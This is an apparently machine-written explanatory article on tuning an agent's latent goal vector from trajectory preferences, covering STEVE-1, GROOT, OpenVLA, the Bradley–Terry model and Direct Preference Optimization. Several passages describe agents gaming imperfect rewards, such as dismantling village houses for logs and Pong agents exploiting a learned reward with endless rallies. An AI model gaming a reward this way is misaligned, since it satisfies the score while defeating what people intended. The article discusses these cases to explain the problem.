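# Learning an agent's goal representation from preferences between its trajectories

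## Instructions, goals and preferences: the background

Learning a goal representation from preferences is a method for adapting an artificial agent that follows instructions. Such an agent turns each instruction into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and uses the vector to choose its actions. An experimenter records many of the agent's attempts at a task and marks some as better than others. Optimization then adjusts the vector to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable, while the agent's neural network stays unchanged. Researchers have tried the method in the video game Minecraft and on models that control robot arms.

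Collecting wood in Minecraft shows why the vector might need adjusting. GROOT, an agent that takes its instructions as video, receives a clip of a player chopping trees and should then do the same wherever it is. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference*, report that GROOT's performance on this task varies significantly with the clip. Researchers look for a good clip by trial and error, and their judgement of a clip's quality is not always reliable.

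Wording also matters for robots. OpenVLA is a model that maps a camera image and a sentence to movements of a robot arm. Zhao and colleagues report that its developers found a large gap in performance between the prompts "Pepsi can" and "Pepsi", but they give no numbers. The model's own paper, *OpenVLA* (2024), lists only one wording for the can in its tests on a Google robot, "Pick Pepsi Can", with four successes in five trials, so the size of the gap remains unclear.

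Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues rephrased the instructions of LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and found that minor changes of syntax could cut OpenVLA's success rate by over 50 per cent (*Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*). *Nouns, Not Modifiers* tested OpenVLA in 20 simulated scenes. The model was correct in 90 per cent of trials when the instruction named the object, but performed at about chance when the instruction identified the object by its distance (52.5 per cent) or its position (47.5 per cent). Accuracy was 80 per cent for "right" and 15 per cent for "left", so the model tended to go right regardless of the instruction.

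An agent that fails a task may therefore lack the skill, or it may have the skill but have received an instruction that does not elicit it. Zhao and colleagues describe a task with a trident, a Minecraft weapon, that their agent never completed when they instructed it with ordinary gameplay videos. They recorded 20 attempts by human players and adjusted only the agent's goal vector to imitate them. The agent then succeeded several times, though its success rate stayed low. Because the network's weights had not changed, it must already have been able to produce the successful behaviour, which supports the researchers' view that only a suitable prompt was missing. These few successes show that such situations exist, but not how common they are.

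### A Minecraft agent and its goal

Minecraft is a game of exploring and building in a landscape made of blocks. The agents in this research see roughly what a human player sees, a first-person view, and act through key presses and mouse movements. Such agents are usually called "embodied" because they act from a place inside their world, and their own movements help determine what they see next. To get wood, an agent has to turn until a tree comes into view, walk up to the trunk and hold the attack button until a log breaks off. The game is also "open-world", which means that it prescribes no route and no single objective. A player may farm, mine, fight or build a castle. The same task, such as collecting wood, may come up in another climate zone, on another randomly generated map or from another starting point.

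An agent's policy is the function, here a neural network, that chooses its next action from what it observes. It is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A policy for gathering wood should give a high probability to holding the attack button when a trunk fills the screen, and to turning or walking when only grass is in view. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and a rollout is the act of running the policy in the environment to produce one. Rollouts under the same instruction differ because the policy draws its actions at random from these probabilities and the terrain varies. One attempt may end with six logs and the next with one, so an experimenter can compare them.

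A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input and behaves differently for different goals. If a sheep is standing beside an oak, the agent should walk to the tree when g stands for wood and to the sheep when g stands for wool. In GROOT, and in STEVE-1, a Minecraft agent that accepts text as well as video, g is a latent goal, a vector that another part of the agent, the encoder, produces from the instruction. GROOT's latent goal has 512 numbers, which nobody sets by hand or can interpret individually. A clip of someone chopping birches in the rain shows the chopping, but also the birches, the rain and the player's way of walking, and the encoder may preserve any of these in the latent goal.

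Zhao and colleagues argue that the vector produced from an instruction does not always match the intention behind it, so another vector may suit the task better than the one produced from a person's chosen clip. Their method, Preference Goal Tuning (PGT), searches directly for a better vector and keeps the policy frozen.

### Why people compare attempts

Searching for a better vector requires a definition of "better". Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, usually defines it with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step. A trajectory's score is the sum of these numbers. Even a simple rule can reward unwanted behavior. If an agent collecting wood in Minecraft gets one point per log, it could score as well by dismantling village houses, which also contain logs, as by cutting down trees.

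Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose reward is hard to write. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the person who wrote the function. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Reward* that developing a suitable function also takes considerable human effort. For some tasks, there is no obvious rule on which to base a reward. Zhao and colleagues left Minecraft's building tasks out of their tests because the game supplies no reward for them.

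People can instead demonstrate a task if they are able to perform it. Many people can play Minecraft, but few could control a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. Judging such a machine's actions one by one is hardly easier. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that people have trouble telling whether a single action in a single state is good, and recommends asking them to rank stretches of behaviour.

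To compare two attempts, a judge only has to recognize the better one. Suppose an agent brings in four logs but falls into a ravine on the way. It is hard to say whether that deserves five or seven out of ten, and the same viewer may answer differently tomorrow. Most viewers could still say whether they prefer it to a run with three logs and no fall. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. However, each comparison provides little information, roughly one bit, and doesn't include a reason.

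### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning such answers into something a computer can optimize takes an assumption about how people answer. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Their model gives every item a hidden score and makes the chance of preferring one item a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. For trajectories with scores R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), where τ₁ ≻ τ₂ means that the judge prefers the first:

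P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / [exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)]))

If one wood-collecting run scores 2 and another scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so a judge should choose the first run about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises the figure to 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73 because only the difference matters, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the scores. Christiano and colleagues liken the model to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

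In practice, the scores are unknown and have to be estimated from people's recorded choices. A fitting procedure looks for the scores that make those choices most probable, by minimizing the sum of −log P over them. In the example, each choice of the first run adds 0.31 to the sum and each choice of the second adds 1.31, so if judges repeatedly chose the second run, fitting would raise its score above the first run's.

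The model assumes that people almost never make mistakes when two items' scores are far apart, but real people make mistakes on easy comparisons too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer was random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95. The model also gives each item a single score, a simplification that is harder to fix. It implies that someone who likes one run for its logs and another for its care trades logs against care at a fixed rate.

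### Learning a reward from comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the technique its modern form. Earlier researchers had also trained agents on human rankings, but mostly in much simpler settings. The 2017 system consisted of two neural networks, a policy and a reward model that predicted how much reward each step deserved. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's trajectories and chose the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare. The researchers fitted the reward model to these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the total predicted reward over each clip as its score. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise the predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplied new clips.

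Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games and fell well short on others. A backflip was the task closest to the method's purpose, because nobody had a reward function for it. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips repeatedly, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the authors made themselves in less than an hour.

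Christiano and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference version that their approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". They represented the goal as a reward model, and the policy still had to learn the behaviour through long training against that model. A goal-conditioned policy has already learned a range of behaviours, so we can use the preference comparisons to adjust its goal input instead of training it further.

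### Intention, comparisons and behaviour

What a person intends, what their comparisons express and what the vector makes the agent do can all differ, whichever route an experimenter takes. For example, someone might want wood for a cabin but object to damage in the nearby village. Their comparisons can reveal that objection only if some of the recorded attempts pass through the village. The vector may also reproduce the comparisons only in part. It might make the agent go quickly to the trees in the forest where the recordings took place, but wander on a plain.

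The 2017 experiments show how people's comparisons can differ from their intentions. The contractors worked from task descriptions of one or two sentences, so their answers reflected the experimenters' criterion at least as much as any wish of their own. This helped on one task, where the experimenters asked contractors to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was "standing upright". The contractors' answers led to better performance than labels computed from the true reward. In the Atari game Q*bert, however, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game confuse viewers.

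When the task is to collect wood, Minecraft's software can also rank the attempts without judges, by counting the logs. The resulting reward-ranked pairs follow the count exactly, and a person's intention affects them only through the decision to count logs.

An agent's behaviour can diverge from the preferences used to train it, as happened in Pong. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training and used the game's own score to answer them. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned part of the true reward from early play, and the policy later reached situations that no comparison covered.

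An agent with a frozen policy is less able to drift in this way, because the vector can only select among behaviours the policy can already produce. This also limits what comparisons can achieve. If the policy cannot cut down a tree under any goal, no choice of the vector's 512 numbers will make it do so.

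## How agents come to have a latent goal

Training determines what a latent goal vector can express, because that is when the policy learns to act differently for different vectors. In STEVE-1, a vector describes how the screen should look once the task is done, while in GROOT it summarizes a whole stretch of play.

### Two earlier models: VPT and MineCLIP

Both agents draw on VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of web video. Such videos show what a player saw but not which keys the player pressed, so VPT's developers paid contractors to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse. They trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings, a network that infers which action led from one frame to the next, and used it to label the web videos with estimated actions. VPT then learned to predict the player's next action from the frames so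 far, a method called behavioural cloning. The basic model has no input for a goal and mostly runs around and explores.

MineCLIP connects video with language. One network turns 16 consecutive frames, a little under a second of play, into a vector, and another does the same for text. MineCLIP's developers trained both networks on Minecraft videos and their transcripts from the web, using a contrastive objective that pulls the vectors of a matching clip and text together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The vector for a clip of digging should then be closer to the vector for "dig a hole" than to the one for "swim".

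### STEVE-1: a later moment as the goal

Turning VPT into an agent that follows instructions requires recordings labelled with goals, and writing the labels by hand is expensive. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of this work with hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever happened later in a recording as the goal of the actions before it.

Suppose a player crosses a meadow, reaches an oak and knocks out a log at step 150. The researchers compute the MineCLIP vector of the 16 frames ending at that step and attach it to the preceding steps as their goal. The recording now serves as a demonstration of how to get from a meadow to a log, whether or not the player had wanted one. A program picks the goal moments at random, at most 200 steps (ten seconds) apart, so a single recording provides many goals in succession. Training continues as behavioural cloning, except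 that the policy now also receives the goal:

L(θ) = E[−log p_θ(a_t | o₁…o_t, z₁…z_t)]

Here o stands for the frames, a for the player's action, z for the attached goal vectors and θ for the network's weights. VPT first converts each frame into a list of features x, and STEVE-1 adds the goal by replacing x with x + Wz + b, where W is a learned matrix and b is a learned vector.

This fine-tuning used 54 million frames, roughly a month of play, and the whole project cost only $60 in computing, so most of the agent's skill must have come from VPT. When Lifshitz and colleagues started from random weights instead, the same training produced an agent that could gather dirt fairly well but could not find and chop down trees.

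Even with a goal, the policy often fell back on VPT's habits. To counter this, the researchers borrowed classifier-free guidance from image generation. They blanked out the goal in a tenth of the training cases, so that the network could also act without one. During play, the network scores every possible action twice, with and without the goal, and exaggerates the difference:

score = (1 + λ) · score with goal − λ · score without goal

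With λ = 5, an action that scores 2 with the goal and 1 without it ends up at 7, while an action that scores 2 either way stays at 2. On its own, the goal vector influenced the policy only weakly. The best settings of λ let the agent collect 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as it did without guidance.

Text instructions need an extra step because the policy was trained only on vectors of video clips, and MineCLIP's vector for a sentence differs from its vector for a matching clip. A second model, called the prior, converts the sentence's vector into a clip vector. The researchers trained it on 2,000 instructions that people had paired with clips and 8,000 that a language model had written, with further clips found through MineCLIP. The prior samples its output from a distribution, so the same sentence does not always give the same vector.

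Given a suitable text prompt, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT, which was given no goal. It often did even better when the goal came directly from a video clip. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest this is because text is more ambiguous than video and because the prior may lose some of the text's meaning.

Video goals also had problems. Given a clip of someone punching a cow, the agent might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. When the researchers asked for a tower, a well-trained version gathered logs and built a small one, probably because the tower in their example clip was made of logs and the vector encoded the material as well as the task.

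### GROOT: a whole video as the goal

In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that a goal describing only an outcome does not show how to reach it, just as a picture of a finished house does not show how to build it. They use a longer reference video as the instruction instead. Using unlabelled gameplay, their agent jointly learned how to compress a video into a goal and how to act on that goal.

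The argument starts from the problem of predicting how a recording continues. A Minecraft player stands in a grassland with an axe, facing a tree. In some recordings the player chops the tree, and in others the player walks past it. Predicting which will happen requires knowing what the player is trying to do, as well as how the game responds to key presses. If a model receives a variable g that supplies the missing information about the player, g will come to work as a goal.

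Cai and colleagues maximize the probability of the later frames given the earlier ones. Computing it exactly would mean adding up over every possible g, so they maximize a lower bound, as is usual for models with a hidden variable:

log p(s_{t+1}…s_T | s₁…s_t) ≥ E_{g∼q}[log p(s_{t+1}…s_T | s₁…s_t, g)] − D_KL(q(g | s₁…s_T) ‖ p(g | s₁…s_t))

Here s stands for the frames and q for the encoder, which receives the entire clip. The probability of each new frame depends on which action the player chooses and on how the game responds. Training cannot change the game's response, so that part drops out as a constant. Only the policy's probability for the action remains, and the loss to be minimized becomes:

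L = E_{g∼q}[Σ −log π(a_τ | s₁…s_τ, g)] + β · D_KL(q(g | s₁…s_T) ‖ p(g | s₁…s_t))

The sum is the cloning term, which measures how badly the policy, acting as a decoder, reproduces the recorded actions when it receives g. A step adds 0.69 if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. This term rewards the encoder for putting into g anything that makes the actions easier to predict.

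The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term limits how much information about the clip g can hold. The encoder q outputs a bell curve for each number in g, with a mean and a standard deviation, and training draws g from these curves. A second encoder, p, receives only the start of the clip and outputs its own curves. The KL divergence measures how far q's curves differ from p's. If p gives a number a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, moving q's mean from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the divergence, and narrowing q's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 adds 1.81. Encoding a detail lowers the total loss only if it reduces the cloning term by more than β times the divergence it adds. To use the trained agent, someone passes a reference video through q and takes the means as the latent goal.

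GROOT's policy can also use this goal more flexibly than STEVE-1's. Every block of its network has attention layers that select information from the goal based on the current situation. This lets the policy identify which part of the demonstrated task comes next.

The KL term helped when the agent had to transfer a skill to new terrain. GROOT collected about twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood with the term as without it, but the term made no significant difference to shooting with a bow. The geometry of the space also makes some sense. When the researchers spliced a clip of tree-chopping together with one of hunting, the resulting vector lay between the vectors for the two original clips. The agent then chopped trees in a forest and hunted on a plain, at about 60 per cent of its usual performance on each.

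Cai and colleagues compared agents by asking ten players to judge pairs of recordings on 30 tasks. Their conference slides report Elo ratings of 2034 for human players, 1829 for GROOT, 1679 for STEVE-1 and 1500 for VPT. GROOT's lead over STEVE-1 corresponds to winning about 70 per cent of comparisons. The lead was largest on building and tool use, where the procedure matters. In a search for diamonds, each agent received two clips in succession, the first as an instruction to dig down and the second to tunnel sideways. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts, while STEVE-1 failed to stay at the same depth and never found any.

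### The ambiguity of video and GROOT-2

The GROOT loss rewards prediction, and quite different goal spaces can predict equally well. In *GROOT-2* (2025), Cai, Zhang and colleagues call this latent space ambiguity and describe two extremes. In "mechanical imitation", the vector holds something close to the list of actions in the video, and the policy replays them mostly regardless of what is on the screen. In "posterior collapse", the vector holds nothing useful and the policy ignores it. A good goal space lies between these extremes, but a low total loss does not guarantee one, since a smaller cloning term can offset a larger KL term.

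In one example, a reference video shows a player walking forward and mining a diamond. A human viewer understands the goal as "get the diamond", but an agent that has encoded the path may walk into lava when it starts from another place. Both interpretations fit the video, and self-supervised training gives the encoder no information about which one the person meant.

GROOT-2 adds such information through labels. One component of its training, constrained self-imitation, applies GROOT's loss to unlabelled recordings and teaches the policy a wide range of behaviour. The other, human intention alignment, uses recordings that come with a label w, such as a sentence. The encoder turns the label into a goal distribution as well, and the policy has to reproduce the recorded actions from a goal drawn from it. An additional term ties the video to its label:

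−β₂ · E_{g∼e(g|w)}[log e(g | o₁…o_N)]

In this formula, e is the encoder and o₁…o_N are the frames of the video. The term is small when a goal drawn from the label's distribution is also probable under the video's distribution. The label's distribution stays fixed during this step, so training moves the video's distribution towards it. If many diamond videos share a label but follow different paths, the term favours an encoding that keeps the diamond and discards the path.

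The clearest evidence comes from Language Table, in which a simulated robot arm pushes coloured blocks. Given a reference video, the original GROOT succeeded in 8 per cent of trials. It copied the arm's rough movement but ignored the blocks' colours and shapes. GROOT-2, with labels on half of its recordings, succeeded in 76 per cent of trials with video instructions and 82 per cent with text. Removing the labelled loss reduced success with video to 10 per cent, so the labels account for nearly all of the gain. Removing the self-imitation loss reduced success with text to 12 per cent.

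The researchers tested 100 Minecraft tasks in eight groups. With video instructions, success rose from 18 to 37 per cent for combat, from 28 to 48 for hunting and from 22 to 36 for mining, but hardly changed for planting (75 and 77). When hunting, GROOT kept repeating the attack action, while GROOT-2 followed the animal.

Labels covered about 35 per cent of the Minecraft data and half of the data in the main robot tests, though Cai and colleagues describe the labelled set as relatively small. On Language Table, the success rate with text instructions rose from 10 per cent with no labels to 65 per cent with a quarter of the data labelled and 82 per cent with half. Further labels added almost nothing.

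Even with labels, a video can be ambiguous about which goal it shows. GROOT-2 scored about six points lower on Language Table with videos than with text, possibly because a clip of one block moving to another can also show the block moving to a position relative to the other.

### OpenVLA: a sentence with no single vector

OpenVLA, the robot model from the opening section, takes its instruction as ordinary text and has no counterpart to these encoders. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) defines as a pretrained vision-language model fine-tuned to output robot actions. Software splits the instruction "pick Pepsi can" into words or parts of words, called tokens, and looks up a vector, or embedding, for each one in a table. The network processes these embeddings and embeddings computed from the camera image as one sequence, then outputs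 the arm's next movement as more tokens.

The goal is therefore a sequence of embeddings whose length varies with the sentence. Their meaning for the task emerges only inside the network, where every layer mixes them with one another and with the image. To tune the goal while keeping the model's weights frozen, one has to change several input vectors together or add new ones to the sequence. Added vectors that are found by optimization, not taken from real words, are called a soft prompt.

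### How current agents take instructions

Most recent agents for open worlds resemble OpenVLA in this respect. Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) took an early step with *Optimus-2*, which feeds each sub-goal as text to a multimodal language model that controls a Minecraft player. They argue that the goal embeddings of STEVE-1 and GROOT have limited capacity and that adding them to the image features is too crude. The second criticism fits STEVE-1 better than GROOT, which uses attention. Their policy scored 25.7 against GROOT's 19.0 for collecting stone, but only 15.0 against 14.3 for logs, so the advantage over a latent goal depended on the task.

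The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned a Gemini model to build SIMA 2, which plays many 3D games. Its prompt contains the current instruction, which may include a picture or a sketch, and the model writes its key presses and mouse movements as text. Vision, language and action share "a single stream of tokens". When a user tells it to go to the house that is the colour of a ripe tomato, SIMA 2 first reasons in text that the red house must be the target and then walks there. SIMA 2 therefore does part of the interpretation in readable text, while STEVE-1 leaves it to its prior.

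ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) likewise puts the task into the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before it starts. It can also receive video clips, but these are examples of what the controls do. Among more than 800 Minecraft tasks, its best version succeeded in 72 per cent of those that involve exploring and handling objects, while STEVE-1 succeeded in 8 per cent. Game-TARS had trained on over 500 billion tokens from many games and other sources, so the gap reflects much more than how each agent receives its goal.

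Researchers have also let agents rewrite their own instructions. *ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that completed 20 hours of the main story of *Grand Theft Auto V*. A fast policy issues the gamepad commands. It follows a written instruction for the current stage, such as "Drive the car to the dealership", and uses a short plan and a memory of progress. If the road is blocked, the policy revises the plan but keeps the instruction. Once the agent has delivered the car, a slower component writes a new instruction.

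In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents defeated it after 27 hours by writing 2,783 programs that controlled their characters, without a policy trained to press keys.

None of these designs represents the whole goal as a single vector. The instruction remains separable as text, and anyone with access to a model's input embeddings, as with OpenVLA, could in principle tune those. But only agents built like STEVE-1 and GROOT allow direct tuning of a single latent goal.

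### Why the encoder's vector may not be the best one

In those agents, the encoder produces a vector for each instruction, but the training described above does not measure how well the policy then performs the task. MineCLIP learned to match clips with text. GROOT's encoder learned to help predict recorded actions across a huge collection of videos, including those of players who were clumsy or doing several things at once. For a given task, let J(g) be the average score of the policy's rollouts with goal g. The user would like the vector g* that maximizes J(g), but nothing in the training makes the encoder's vector g₀ equal to g*.

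STEVE-1 shows how much the wording of a prompt can affect what an agent does. With the prompt "get dirt", the agent collected 9.2 blocks on average (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 12.7). With a prompt that strung together five versions of the same request, it collected 26.7 (19.9 to 33.5). The weights were the same, so the vector from the short prompt led the policy to collect only about a third of the dirt it could. There may be still better vectors that no sentence or clip would produce.

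Cai and colleagues give a similar explanation for why GROOT is sensitive to the choice of clip. Its goal space is learned without supervision, so it may not fully match how people understand the videos. They propose aligning the goal space with human preferences.

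## How preference pairs become a goal vector

PGT searches for a better vector for one task at a time. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, the 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues describe this as "latent control" of a frozen policy. One round has five steps:

1. The user chooses a prompt, such as a video clip, and the encoder turns it into a vector g₀. The prompt does not have to be a good one.
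2. The frozen policy attempts the task a few hundred times with g₀ as its goal, while software records the trajectories.
3. The user watches the attempts and sorts them into good and bad ones, or a program keeps those with the highest and the lowest scores.
4. A program combines good and bad attempts at random into preference pairs, each with a winner τ_w and a loser τ_l.
5. An optimizer changes only the numbers in the vector, to lower a loss computed from these pairs.

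The new vector, g₁, can then replace g₀ in another round with fresh attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that performance kept improving for up to three rounds. They mention about 300 trajectories when describing their method, and 180 good and 180 bad ones in their list of settings.

The last step requires no further play. The network processes each recorded trajectory and computes how probable the recorded actions are under the current goal vector. Backpropagation is usually used to calculate how a network's output depends on its weights, but it can also calculate how the output depends on an input. It can therefore be used to find how to change each of the 512 numbers in GROOT's goal vector to make a recorded action more or less probable.

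The researchers first adjusted the vector only to imitate the good attempts, but performance fell on three of four tasks, so they used the bad attempts as well.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The loss in the last step adapts one that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) for language models. At the time, developers usually trained such models in the same two stages as Christiano and colleagues, first fitting a reward model r and then using reinforcement learning. In the second stage they also penalized the model for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage:

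maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's responses similar to the text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

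Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives two possible responses a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The better response ends up with a probability of 0.99 when β = 0.2, 0.73 when β = 1, and 0.55 when β = 5.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, because that would mean adding up over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

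r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels from the difference in rewards, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. What remains is a formula for the judge's choices that contains only the policy's own probabilities. Developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, by minimizing

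L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])]

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, this did at least as well as reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### From responses to trajectories

PGT replaces the response with a trajectory and the model's weights with the vector g. The derivation begins with the probability of an entire attempt:

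p_g(τ) = p₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, g) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor is the probability of starting in situation s₀. Each step then adds two factors, the policy's probability of taking the action and the game's probability of what happens next. The same formula with the reference goal g_ref, which is g₀ in the first round, gives p_ref(τ).

Next comes the behaviour one would like to see. Zhao and colleagues define a target distribution that reweights the reference attempts by their quality:

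p*(τ) = p_ref(τ) · exp(βR(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the judge's hidden score for the attempt. The researchers write it as an "energy", the score with its sign reversed. If two attempts are equally probable under the reference goal and βR is 1 higher for one, that one is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the other under the target.

Suppose that some vector g produces exactly this distribution. Putting p_g in the place of p* and taking logarithms gives

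βR(τ) = log[p_g(τ) / p_ref(τ)] + log Z

The Bradley–Terry model, with the same β as a measure of how consistently the judge follows the score, puts the chance of preferring τ_w at σ(βR(τ_w) − βR(τ_l)). Substituting the previous line removes log Z, as in DPO:

P(τ_w ≻ τ_l) = σ(log[p_g(τ_w) / p_ref(τ_w)] − log[p_g(τ_l) / p_ref(τ_l)])

These ratios still seem to require knowledge of how Minecraft works, since p_g includes the game's own probabilities. But the game responds to an action in the same way whatever goal the agent has, so those factors appear above and below the line and cancel. Only the policy's probabilities remain:

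log[p_g(τ) / p_ref(τ)] = Σₜ log[π(aₜ | sₜ, g) / π(aₜ | sₜ, g_ref)]

Let h(g) be this sum for the winner minus the same sum for the loser. This margin measures how much more the new vector favours the winner over the loser than the reference goal did. The loss is the average of −log σ(h(g)) over all pairs. OPPO, the method in *Beyond Reward* by Kang and colleagues, has a different loss because it compares goal vectors instead of action probabilities.

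### The role of β

β has dropped out of the final formula, yet the loss that Zhao and colleagues used in their experiments is −log σ(βh), with β = 0.6. The difference comes from a simplification in the derivation, which uses one β for two quantities. One is how sharply the target favours high scores, and the other is how reliably the judge chooses the higher score. Call them a and b. If they differ, the same algebra gives σ((b/a)·h), so the β of the experiments corresponds to the ratio b/a. A value of 0.6 means that the target distribution is about 1.7 times as sharp as the judge's choices.

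β determines how far the vector has to move to fit a given set of preferences. If judges choose one attempt over another 80 per cent of the time, the best fit has βh = 1.39, so the margin h is 2.3 when β = 0.6 and 13.9 when β = 0.1. As in DPO, a smaller β allows a larger departure from the reference.

The researchers chose β = 0.6 by testing GROOT on collecting wood, then kept it for the other Minecraft tasks and for STEVE-1. The example command in Zhao and colleagues' published code uses 0.1. For the robot model OpenVLA they used 0.3, and 0.5 on one task where the model failed so often that training became less stable. None of these values comes from measuring how consistent a judge is, so β is a tuning parameter and doesn't measure anything about the preferences themselves.

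### An example with three steps

Imagine a policy that can only chop or walk, and whose goal is a single number g. At every step it chops with probability σ(g), regardless of what it sees. The reference goal is 0, so at first it chops half the time. In one recorded pair, the winning trajectory consists of three chops, and the losing one consists of one chop and two walks.

At g = 0, each recording has a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125. At g = 1, the policy chops with probability 0.731, so the winner's probability rises to 0.731³ = 0.391 and the loser's falls to 0.731 × 0.269² = 0.053. The logarithms of their ratios to 0.125 are 1.14 and −0.86, and the margin h is the difference, 2. Each additional chop in the winner adds g to the margin. The winner here has two more chops than the loser, so h = 2g.

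With β = 0.6, the loss is log(1 + e^(−1.2g)), which falls from 0.693 at g = 0 to 0.263 at g = 1. Its slope is −1.2 · σ(−1.2g), which weakens from −0.6 to −0.28 over the same range. In DPO, the same weakening gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because without it their language model could degenerate into poor text.

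The slope never reaches zero, though, so this pair alone puts no upper limit on g. At g = 5, the loss is 0.0025 and the policy chops 99.3 per cent of the time, but a larger g would lower the loss further.

Suppose we add a conflicting pair, in which the winner chopped once and the loser chopped twice, perhaps because the winner happened to start next to a tree. This pair's margin is −g, and the sum of the two pairs' losses is lowest at g = 0.70, where the policy chops two thirds of the time.

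The loss also depends only on the gap between winner and loser. If a winner chopped twice and walked once while the loser only walked, the margin is again 2g. Raising g from 0 to 3 then reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.027, but the winner's probability drops from 0.125 to 0.043, because the vector has overshot the behaviour the judge preferred and the policy now chops almost all the time. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that, in general, DPO and IPO (the alternative described below) control the ratio between two responses, but not how close each response's probability stays to the reference.

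### One-sided preferences

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) raised this problem as an objection to DPO. If judges always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty that should keep the policy near the reference has no effect when the data are most one-sided.

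Unanimous comparisons are common in small datasets. If people prefer one response 80 per cent of the time, three comparisons will all favour that response with a probability of 0.51. In a small experiment with three possible actions, the researchers recorded one comparison for each pair, and one action won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps on these results, the DPO policy always chose the winning action, however strong they made the regularization. In another experiment, an action that had never won ended up with a probability of zero. The researchers argue that the older two-stage method suffers less because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps it from fitting infinite rewards.

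Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) still call over-optimization in DPO "well-known" in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. To avoid it, they train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour the responses on which the policies agree.

The objection applies to PGT because a program that ranks attempts by the number of logs always puts six logs above two, so every reward-ranked pair is one-sided. Conflicts between pairs, as in the example, could still constrain the vector, but there may be too few of them. For small changes in g, each trajectory's log-ratio is roughly a weighted sum of the changes in g's 512 numbers, with different weights for each trajectory. Since there are only 360 trajectories, there is generally some direction of change in g that raises every winner's log-ratio above every loser's,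 even if the labels are arbitrary. The vector is therefore not small relative to the data, even though it is tiny compared with the 86 million weights that full fine-tuning changes.

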